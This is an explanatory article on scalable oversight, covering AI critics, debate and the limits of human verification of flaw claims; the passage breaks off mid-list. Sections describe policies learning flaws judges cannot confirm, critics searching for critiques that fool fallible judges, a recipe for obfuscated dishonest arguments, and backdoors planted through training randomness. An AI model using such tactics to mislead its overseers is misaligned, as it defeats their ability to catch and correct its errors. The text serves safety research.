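# The verifiable-flaw ceiling: AI critiques that humans cannot confirm

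## How AI critiques help people supervise AI, and the worry about their limit

The verifiable-flaw ceiling is a limit on one method of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. In this method, an AI model points out errors in another model's output and a person checks each alleged error, so the method can only remove errors the person can confirm. The name is a descriptive label, not an established term. The worry about this limit predates working AI critics, and several researchers who later built such critics have raised it about their own work. Their work is part of scalable oversight, the search for reliable ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided.

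### Why human feedback needs help

Developers train many chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request and say which is better, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the chat model, called the policy, toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This is practical because people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues noted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

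That advantage shrinks as the policy improves. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a post about the same work, explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. As models improved, mathematics tests moved in about five years from grade-school arithmetic to research-level questions that take experts days. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write new test questions, confirm the reference answers or assess a solution as a whole.

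A rater who cannot assess an answer will still prefer one of the two shown, and training will reward whatever drove that preference. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) feared that a model might learn to give solutions that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

### The critique loop

Their remedy was to give the evaluator an assistant. After the policy answers a question, a critic, which may be a copy of the policy, reads both and makes a flaw claim, a statement that something specific is wrong. The judge, usually a person, confirms or rejects the claim, and the verdict feeds into the reward for the answer. This method depends on the judge's task being easy. Saunders and colleagues illustrate the assumption with software, where verifying a bug takes less work than finding one. Both they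 and McAleese and colleagues found that critics help people catch more errors.

The critic is also trained on a reward that comes from people. For CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4, contractors rated sample critiques, a reward model learned to predict those ratings, and the critic was optimised against the reward model. A judge who cannot tell a good flaw claim from a bad one therefore corrupts the training signal for both the policy and the critic. McAleese and colleagues anticipated this problem on a small scale. They planted known bugs in the training code partly because contractors might struggle to validate free-form critiques that "make obscure claims".

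### A flaw that a reader can confirm

OpenAI demonstrates CriticGPT on a small security bug. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and then checks whether the result starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique was that users could bypass this check with symlinks or by "naming directories similarly".

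Suppose the machine also has a directory called /safedir_evil. The path /safedir_evil/passwords.txt begins with the same eight characters as /safedir, so it passes the test even though the file is outside the permitted directory. A reader who has never programmed can confirm this in a minute by writing one string under the other, though few such readers would have found the flaw themselves.

Checking the remark about symlinks takes a little more knowledge. A symlink is a file that points to another file, so one inside /safedir can lead anywhere on the disk. The judge has to know that the Python function in the answer does not follow symlinks. CriticGPT recommended a function called commonpath, or some more robust method. On its own, commonpath fixes the problem with similar names but not the one with symlinks, because it too only compares text. A judge who checks the point about names and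 accepts the rest unchecked has accepted an incomplete fix.

### When pointing it out is not enough

Suppose the policy now writes a whole file server, tens of thousands of lines long, and the critic claims that a certain combination of permitted requests lets a user read files outside the safe directory. If the critic can supply the requests, the judge can confirm the flaw as before, by running them and seeing the forbidden file appear. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, a co-author of both critique papers, discussed a harder variant in which the proof of the bug is a complicated test case and the judge needs another assistant to look for bugs in the test case.

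In a harder case, the critic's reason depends on how all the modules behave together, under timing conditions that nobody can reproduce on demand. The critic can write the reason out in full, but a judge who can't follow it has little besides the critic's past record to help decide whether the flaw is real or invented. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested much simpler cases, mostly short snippets, and did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines and are hard to explain.

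Finding a flaw and confirming it are separate abilities, and a critique helps only with the first. Suppose an answer contains ten real flaws, and a judge with a given amount of time, tools and training could confirm seven of them once a critic pointed them out. A mediocre critic that names four of those seven confirmable flaws leads to about four corrections, while a perfect critic that names all ten leads to about seven. Improving the critic can't raise the number beyond that. The judge would need more time, better tools or more training, or someone would need to find a better way to present the evidence.

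Marro and colleagues formalize the same idea. A judge with a fixed budget examines a flaw claim and its evidence, then returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. An answer passes if no critic produces a claim of error that the judge upholds. Because they require judges who never uphold a bad claim, an upheld claim shows that the answer is wrong, but the lack of one shows only that the answer survived scrutiny. Their scoring excludes unresolved disputes, which is sensible for ranking models but awkward for training them. If training ignores unresolved claims, the policy is not penalized for flaws that nobody can confirm. If training treats those claims as correct, the critic can earn reward by inventing flaws.

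### How researchers have put the worry

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrived at this worry by sorting tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In still harder tasks, people cannot recognise good work without help, and a system might both answer and point out flaws in answers. "Flaws themselves may be too hard to judge", they continue, since an alleged flaw can have flaws of its own, which can have flaws in turn. Their proposal, debate, has two opposed models keep objecting to each other until they reach a statement that the judge can assess, which assumes that such a statement exists.

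Saunders and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of their own method, noting that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, the answer to how to solve climate change may depend on complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. Each helper question is about as hard to evaluate as the one it was supposed to help with. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 post that some work is so complex that an expert could misjudge it even with a critic's help.

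Leike came closest to stating the ceiling itself in his talk. He suggested that, with critics to help, people could use all the alignment research (research on getting AI to do what people intend) that has no flaws they could confirm "if pointed out to us". That would include any work whose flaws they could not confirm. Leike immediately asked how anyone would know whether people could evaluate every flaw a critic raised in a particular proposal, and he called this one of the core difficulties.

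Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Today's methods depend on people reading and understanding what models produce. He wrote that once models are so capable that on many tasks "we don't understand their actions anymore", many of those methods will not work in the same way, and progress will feel like raising a score on a test that people can neither look at nor fully trust. He called this an unsolved problem. He also reported that his colleagues had devoted much of their oversight research in 2025 to "hard fuzzy tasks" without getting far, and that they did not really know why.

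The bleakest version of this worry is about plans. Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal, contains the sentence "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". The rest of the sentence limits the claim to outputs that could be used to safely save the world, but only after a check. By "pivotal" Yudkowsky means strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky argues that such a plan would exploit facts people do not know, so they could not work out its consequences. Similarly, someone in the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. The argument extends to critiques, because a critic that says "this step ends in disaster" is making the kind of prediction the judge cannot check.

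### The principle that evaluation is easier than generation

Leike has nonetheless been optimistic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains. Computer scientists mostly believe that some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a sport they could never play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. He also cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review. Its committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers.

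Not all of these examples bear on claims about flaws. The spectator reads a scoreboard and the shopper tries the phone, so both judge mostly from results they can observe. Critiques are most needed where no such result is available, or where waiting for one is dangerous. The NeurIPS figures are more relevant, but they measure agreement, and two committees can agree because both overlooked the same error. Even if checking is easier than discovering, it may not be easy enough. A proof could be ten times easier to check than to discover and still be too hard for any human to check. Leike partly concedes this when he writes that layering AI assistance on AI assistance will not scale indefinitely and only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

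He gave the exceptions himself. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, and the market stays full of bad ones because buyers have no laboratory to test them. A chemist can confirm this flaw but a shopper cannot, so the ceiling depends on the judge's equipment as well as on the flaw.

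Other exceptions are closer to AI. Leike warned that evaluation may become much harder when the thing being evaluated was built to deceive. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know the trick would miss it. A critic could mention the trick, but the evaluator would still have to establish whether these particular random numbers hide anything. If a program might contain a trojan, nobody can safely run it to test it, so rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw.

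Leike claims that the principle holds for alignment research, whether or not it holds elsewhere. He argued that if it did not, someone who solved the alignment problem could never convince anyone else, because nobody could tell that the solution was any good. This argument is better evidence that the principle matters than that it is true. He proposed discarding outputs that come with no evidence at all.

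### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the worry is that a given judge will be unable to confirm some real flaws. Leike grants this in his exceptions, and Marro and colleagues write it into their definitions. Critiques can still be very useful if the flaws the judge can't confirm are mostly minor.

The strong version of the worry is that the most serious flaws are the ones people cannot confirm. This requires an argument that more serious flaws tend to be harder to confirm. Yudkowsky argues that the most valuable outputs draw on knowledge people lack, so people cannot trace the steps with the largest consequences. Training could produce the same correlation even if the policy is not malicious, because penalising only the flaws people can confirm favours answers with flaws they cannot confirm.

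John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a similar argument from household goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He argues that almost any object in a house, if researched in depth, will usually turn out to be bad in ways that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no incentive to fix flaws that buyers do not notice, and Wentworth expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way. This is weaker evidence for the strong version than it looks. The defects are hard to find, which is the problem a critic is meant to solve, but by his own description they are unambiguous once somebody does the research, so they are not especially hard to confirm.

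His other, more damaging premise is that people do not understand what they want well enough to judge whether they have received it. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for the buyer's long-term values. The buyer cannot check the proof without knowing whether its assumptions about those values are right. Another commenter replies that a reviewer who cannot follow something can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the danger is confined to cases where the reviewer feels sure and is wrong. The commenter thinks such cases are rare with a good reviewer.

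In reply to the strong version, Leike argued in January 2026 that people need to build a system that they can trust and that does alignment research about as well as they do, and then leave the harder problem to it. They would not have to check the work of a superintelligence themselves. They could still read what the system produced, since it would be in their own field. Wentworth thinks this sort of handover has a real chance of success but does not expect it to work usually, because the people delegating would still not know what to pay attention to.

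## What complexity theory says about checking a single flaw claim

The principle that evaluation is easier than generation has an exact counterpart in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues used this theory to motivate debate, and Saunders and colleagues used it to motivate critiques. One can also use it to define the ceiling precisely, by specifying which flawed outputs would survive training against a perfect critic. The implications for human judges are less certain, and Irving and colleagues call their own complexity arguments "analogies only".

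### Solving, checking and refuting

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. They count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on an input of length n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

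NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time checker can verify by itself. The standard example is satisfiability. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and the question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take a very long search, but anyone who has one can check it by substituting the values. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. For example, if the question is whether a formula is true under every assignment, one assignment that makes it false proves that the answer is "no".

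Some questions have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of whether a number has a divisor, other than 1, below some limit. The number 91 has no such divisor up to 5, and the factorization 7 × 13 proves it, since both factors are prime and a number has only one prime factorization. Nobody knows of a comparable certificate for "no" answers to satisfiability. If every unsatisfiable formula had one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

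Harder questions alternate between "there is" and "for every". An example is whether there is a chess move such that, for every reply, the first player can win on the next turn. The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by the number of such layers. NP is its first level, and questions at the second level, written Σ₂P, have the form "there is an x such that for every y". PSPACE sits above the whole hierarchy and is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A typical PSPACE question is who wins a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other to make it false. Researchers expect all these classes to be different, but they have not even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

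### The judge as a polynomial-time checker

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, gave the models unlimited computing power, and asked which questions a model could learn to answer correctly if H supplied all the feedback. Saunders and colleagues similarly assigned training methods to the levels. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

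| What the judge does | Formula | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question unaided | H(q) | P | Imitating human demonstrations |
| Checks an answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning from human ratings |
| Checks a critique of an answer | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-step debate, or ratings made with a critic's help |
| Follows a fixed number n of alternating moves | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-step debate |
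| Follows a number of moves that grows with the question | The same, with more layers | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

The judge has the same ability in every row but gets different help, and in this picture each round of criticism adds a level. Saunders and colleagues assign the bottom level to feedback in which people edit the model's answers, because an editor has to produce the improvement as well as recognise it.

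### Deriving the ceiling

Let x be the policy's output and y a flaw claim together with its evidence. Write V(x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if the judge rejects it or can't decide. A good critique is a certificate that x is flawed, and V is the procedure that checks it.

Supervision by critique needs V to be sound and complete. V is sound if the judge accepts a claim only when the output is flawed, and complete if every flawed output has some y that the judge accepts. Being strict can make a judge sound, since a judge who accepts nothing is perfectly sound, but it does not make the judge complete.

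Now suppose V is sound but not complete, and that training works perfectly. Whenever V would accept a critique of an output, the critic finds one and the policy loses reward. The policy therefore learns to produce only outputs for which V(x, y) = 0 for every y. These include all flawless outputs and any flawed outputs for which V rejects every critique, and both kinds get the same reward.

For example, suppose the policy can give five answers to a question, two sound and three flawed, and the judge would accept a critique of only one of the flawed answers. Perfect training eliminates that answer, but two of the remaining four are still flawed, and the critics' feedback does not distinguish them from the two sound ones.

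Saunders and colleagues explained why critiques suit the second level of the hierarchy by describing the standard problem at that level as whether there is an answer with "no recognizable critique". In complexity theory, the formula defines correctness, so an answer x is correct if no critique y defeats it. In supervision, whether an answer is flawed is a separate fact from whether a critique can defeat it. A bridge design may be unsafe even if no argument would persuade the judge of it. The theorem that critiques reach Σ₂P therefore covers tasks in which every flawed answer has a checkable flaw, but it gives no reason to think that a particular real task is one of them.

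### Claims about a Boolean formula

A small formula shows how much depends on what the policy asserts. Take two variables, a and b, and three conditions, called clauses, which must all hold:

- a OR b
- (NOT a) OR b
- a OR (NOT b)

Only one assignment satisfies all three, with both variables true.

Suppose the policy outputs a = true and b = false as an assignment that satisfies the formula. The critic points to the clause "(NOT a) OR b", and the judge sees that both halves are false. Even if the formula had a million clauses, the judge would have to read only this one. Saunders and colleagues used this as one of their artificial critique tasks, in which the right critique of a wrong assignment is a clause it violates.

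If the policy instead says that no assignment works, the critic replies with a = b = true. The judge then has to check every clause, which takes longer but is still routine. The critic may have had to search an enormous number of assignments to find this one, but the judge doesn't have to repeat that search.

Adding a fourth clause, (NOT a) OR (NOT b), rules out the one assignment that worked, so nothing satisfies the formula. Suppose the policy's output is that some assignment does, without naming it. The critic can list all four assignments and show that each violates a clause, but with 100 variables the list would have about 10³⁰ entries. Many unsatisfiable formulas have a shorter refutation based on some pattern in their clauses. But a method that gave a short, checkable refutation for every unsatisfiable formula would make NP equal to coNP. If the two classes differ, as most theorists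 expect, then some false claims of this kind have no refutation that the judge could check in polynomial time, however good the critic is.

The judge can avoid this difficulty by counting the claim "some assignment works" as flawed unless the policy names the assignment. If the claim is false, any assignment the policy names will fail, and the critic can point to a single clause it violates. The difficulty returns when the claim has one more layer of quantifiers.

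Suppose a formula describes a power grid, with some variables for lines that have failed and others for switches that the operators can set. The policy claims that for every pattern of failures, some switch setting keeps the grid running. The critic names a pattern for which no setting works. This flaw claim is true and completely specific, but a judge who hears only the critique can't confirm it, because the judge would have to establish that every setting fails, which in general has no short certificate. The policy can't be expected to supply the evidence in advance either, since it would need a repair for each of exponentially many patterns.

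### What a judge gains by asking questions

So far the judge has received a critique and checked it. In an interactive proof, the judge can also question the model that makes a claim (the prover) and can choose the questions at random. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge with random numbers and a single untrusted prover can decide every question in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. A critic could therefore convince the judge that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

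The method turns logic into arithmetic. Take the formula "a AND b". The policy truthfully says that some assignment satisfies it, and a dishonest critic claims that none does. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes a × b. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of a × b over the four combinations of 0 and 1. The true sum is 1, while the critic claims 0. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

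1. The judge asks for the sum over b alone, as an expression in a. The honest reply is a. But a takes the values 0 and 1, which add up to 1 and contradict the critic's claim. The critic must send a false expression whose two values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and sets a to it. The true sum is now 37, and the critic's expression has committed it to 0.
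3. The judge asks for the expression in b. The critic again has to send a false one, such as 0.
4. The judge picks another random number, say 52, and works out 37 × 52 directly. The remainder is 5, not 0, so the critic fails.

The judge accepts only straight-line expressions here, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one point. At each random choice, a lie therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected, and the critic's total chance of deceiving the judge is at most about 2%. A larger modulus makes that chance negligible. With 100 variables, the judge needs about 100 rounds of modest arithmetic, while the critic has to add up about 10³⁰ terms.

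This method has a serious limitation for AI oversight because the judge must evaluate the formula at values such as 37, which are neither true nor false. That is easy for an explicit formula, but a lawyer who can say whether a contract clause is acceptable cannot answer for a clause whose truth value is 37. Human judgment behaves like what complexity theory calls an oracle, a source of answers that one can consult but not look inside. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the proof of Shamir's theorem does not work when the computation consults an oracle. It also cites an earlier result that no efficient single-prover method can work for all such computations. If the final answer depends on every oracle reply being right, the judge has to check every reply.

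Chen and colleagues then show that a single prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to a list of all the judgments used, and the judge tests a random sample of them. If the computation tolerates 5% wrong judgments and the prover has falsified more than that, a sample of 40 has at most about a 13% chance of missing all the false ones. Repeating the test reduces this risk.

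Requiring robustness is reasonable for a survey or an average, but it seems much less reasonable for flaws. Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as their motivating example. If every passage must be correct, the contract isn't robust, because one bad passage in a thousand makes it defective. They suggest adding redundancy by asking several people or rephrasing the question. That protects against a careless reader, but it doesn't make a small sample any more likely to include the bad passage.

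### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate avoids the oracle problem by using a second model. In the power grid dispute, one more move is enough. The critic has named a pattern of failures, so the policy must name a switch setting that handles it, and the judge checks whether that setting keeps the grid running. If the setting fails, the judge upholds the flaw claim without checking any others. This is sound only if the policy would have found a working setting if one existed.

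Irving and colleagues illustrate longer disputes by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her number is wrong:

- Alice says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob picks 9 to 16.
- She says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
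- She says one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks 15 and 16.
- She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15.

The judge only has to add up the numbers at each step and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would end after about 100 steps. Bob is essential because if a total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and he knows which.

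Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer. The proof is short because a PSPACE question has the form of a game with alternating moves. It also holds when the judge consults an oracle, because it doesn't require turning the human's judgments into arithmetic.

The judge also doesn't need to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect. In their cross-examination method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge inspects 23 bits, 20 of which identify the step. They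 prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide.

Within the theory, debate raises the ceiling a long way, because a flaw doesn't need a certificate that the judge could check alone, as long as an honest debater can win the argument about it. This result depends on strong conditions. Chen and colleagues say that the debaters must have the right incentives and equal ability, and that one of them must be truthful. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may lie in ways he can't refute, and they propose using the same model for both.

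The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this a "too-strong assumption", but relaxing it creates other problems. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of even NP-complete problems, let alone PSPACE ones. They add that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

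The last condition is that the dispute ends in a step the judge can decide, but some errors are not located in any one step. In a simulation with random noise, such as a forecast, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the outcome is very improbable. The other debater can narrow the dispute to any step, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it. Irving and colleagues, who give this example, left finding a natural debate protocol for it as an open problem.

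### Where people differ from the checker

The checker V is a fixed procedure that never errs, but people make mistakes. Against an unlimited critic, even a judge who is right 99.9999% of the time is not nearly as good as a perfect one, because the derivation lets the critic search all possible y. If one in a million worthless critiques would fool the judge, a critic choosing among a billion will find about a thousand that succeed, and it needs only one. The policy can likewise search for flawed outputs whose true critiques the judge wrongly rejects. An error rate measured on ordinary critiques is therefore a poor guide to the judge's performance on critiques that a strong model has selected.

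Lechner and colleagues studied how such errors affect debaters modeled as learners who see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. They count how often the proposed answer is wrong. Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner could be forced to make with a perfect judge, and let k be the number of wrong verdicts the judge gives. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a term that matters less as k grows. In debate, there are problems where the total is proportional to k times d. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to something like a thousand wrong answers. They constructed these worst cases to prove a bound, so the result shows that small error rates can cause many wrong answers, but not that they usually do.

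Human errors are also systematic. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A majority vote of several judges would help correct errors caused by inattention, but would do little about a false belief they all share. Irving and colleagues hope that above some threshold of judge competence, debate is limited mainly by the models, but they leave open whether people reach that threshold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper, explicitly assumes that human inputs "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers".

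People also differ from V in how many steps they can carry out. Polynomial time limits how fast the effort grows with the size of the input, but it still allows checks that no person could finish. A check that takes n³ steps on a program of 10,000 lines needs a trillion steps, which would take a person more than 30,000 years at one step a second. A judge with software can confirm such a flaw if the check is mechanical. If each step needs human judgment, the judge cannot confirm the flaw, even though the check is easy by the standards of complexity theory.

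V always gives the same verdict on the same critique, but people can learn. Someone who has studied the subject for a month may confirm a flaw that meant nothing to them at first. So the set of flaws that survive training, which the derivation treats as fixed, can shrink in practice, though the theory doesn't predict how fast.

The hardest difference to assess concerns concepts the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so the free functor is unique. If both debaters accept the premises, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. But the judge has confirmed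 only that inference, and couldn't explain the theorem or say whether it was the one anyone needed. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they didn't know whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

Mathematics is a favourable case for checking because its terms have fixed definitions and its rules work regardless of what the terms mean. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can formalize, so a judge can't mechanically check an inference about, for example, whether a plan leaves people better off. Lechner and colleagues suspect that an AI's main advantage over people will be facts it has learned about the world rather than raw computing power. If so, a critic may call a plan flawed because of a regularity it learned from a vast amount of data. There may be no short certificate for that regularity, and no single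 step at which the judge could see that it holds.

Chen and colleagues end with a related open problem. The judge in their model is too weak to carry out the computation but has a full description of it. They ask whether any protocol could work for a judge who lacks that description, as people do when they train an AI on a task they don't know how to perform.

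## How unconfirmable flaws differ from obfuscated arguments and unspoken knowledge

A flaw can survive criticism for reasons unrelated to whether the judge could confirm it. Two of these reasons, obfuscated arguments and unspoken knowledge, are easy to mistake for the verifiable-flaw ceiling, and each has its own research literature. The three cases differ in what the critic and the judge can each do.

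All three problems could arise with the file server that lets users read forbidden files. In an obfuscated argument, the policy defends the server with thousands of steps of reasoning. The critic has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but neither model can find the false step. With unspoken knowledge, the critic can tell that the server is unsafe but can't or doesn't say what is wrong with it. At the ceiling, the critic describes the flaw in full, but the judge can't establish whether the description is true.

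| Failure | Can the critic tell that something is wrong? | Can the critic say what? | Could the judge confirm it if told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No, and nor can the policy | Yes |
| Unspoken knowledge | Yes | No, or not without prompting | Perhaps |
| Verifiable-flaw ceiling | Yes | Yes | No |

A critic that searched better would help with obfuscated arguments, and a more articulate one would help with unspoken knowledge, but neither would raise the verifiable-flaw ceiling.

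### The physics debates

The obfuscated arguments problem came out of experiments in which people played every role. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics problems in which the debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

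Dishonest debaters found many tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, some debaters left a word vague and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions one of the speaker's teammates, who has not seen how the debate continued. But dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find without going through every step, and the researchers had no remedy for this.

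The problems included one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The researchers drew each argument as a tree, in which the answers to subquestions together imply the answer above them. At the early branches of the trees for dishonest arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Honest arguments were long too, so distrusting long arguments would not have solved the problem. Two honest trees had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many steps could have invalidated the argument. In these trees, the widest disagreement at any final step was between about 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut learned from many similar problems. A judge without that experience can't check the shortcut, so the expert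 has to write out a longer argument.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the errors.

### The RSA-2048 example

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both can run a primality test, a fast procedure that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both know that such factors exist. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

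1. The honest debater reports that the number failed the test and offers a proof that the test works. The proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about such numbers.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. X is chosen so that the two claims seem equally likely.
3. The honest debater replies that at least one of these claims must be false, but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably say which could ask again about smaller and smaller ranges until only a factor was left.
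4. The dishonest debater says the same about the honest proof: one of its parts must be false, though it is impossible to say which.
5. Both sides split their claims further. At each stage one debater says that a claim is true, and the other says that it is probably true but has a small chance of being false.

Every step of the honest proof is true, and so is almost every step of the dishonest argument. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a thousand at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Yet this flaw is about as easy to confirm as a flaw can be, because once someone names a factor, the judge can check it with a single division.

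Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding an error in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find one would then be good evidence that the proof is right. They saw no such difference in difficulty in the physics arguments.

### A recipe for obfuscation

A dishonest debater can use a general method. The debater starts with the answer to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and assuming it must help support the answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and implies the answer, then defends each new claim in the same way. After many rounds, either the claim being defended is true or the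 debater has enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let F be a false statement and A a statement with an even chance of being true. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of the two is false, but finding out which one requires determining whether A is true. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using new even-chance statements. That gives four claims, exactly one of them false and each equally likely to be the false one. After twenty rounds there are about a million claims, and only one is false.

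### What limited debaters can establish

The PSPACE theorem assumes unlimited debaters, who would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that limited debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by unpacking only a few parts of it, but they concluded that this was overly optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. In effect, the complete argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out.

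A longer argument can still be trustworthy if it is robust, meaning that it would take many errors to overturn it, because a random check would then probably find one of them. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no justification that is either short enough or robust enough. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

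Leike replied in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could easily supervise the primality example with AI assistance. An assistant can explain how primality tests work, and the judge can then accept a test result as enough evidence without looking for a factor. This answers the primality example, which Barnes and Christiano had already partly conceded, but the physics debates are harder to answer this way because the experts had no similarly short explanation.

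Leike accepted that some tasks would lack evidence. He imagined a policy whose code relies on an "intuition" that a certain number is prime, with no evidence for it. The intuition might be reliable, or the policy might be sneaking in a bug. A critic can point out that the evidence is missing, and Leike would then discard the code. If the intuition was right, discarding the code incurs an alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to keep a system under reliable supervision.

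### Measuring what critics leave unsaid

Leike thought that if such intuitions were widespread, a method from his team's work on critiques should detect some of them. Saunders and colleagues had trained one model to write answers, to estimate whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write critiques. They compared these abilities by asking how good an answer each one leads to:

- **Generation** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
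- **Discrimination** is the quality of the best of N answers, where the model's own estimate of which is least likely to be flawed decides which is best.
- **Critique** is the quality of the best of N answers when the model writes a critique of each one. A person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

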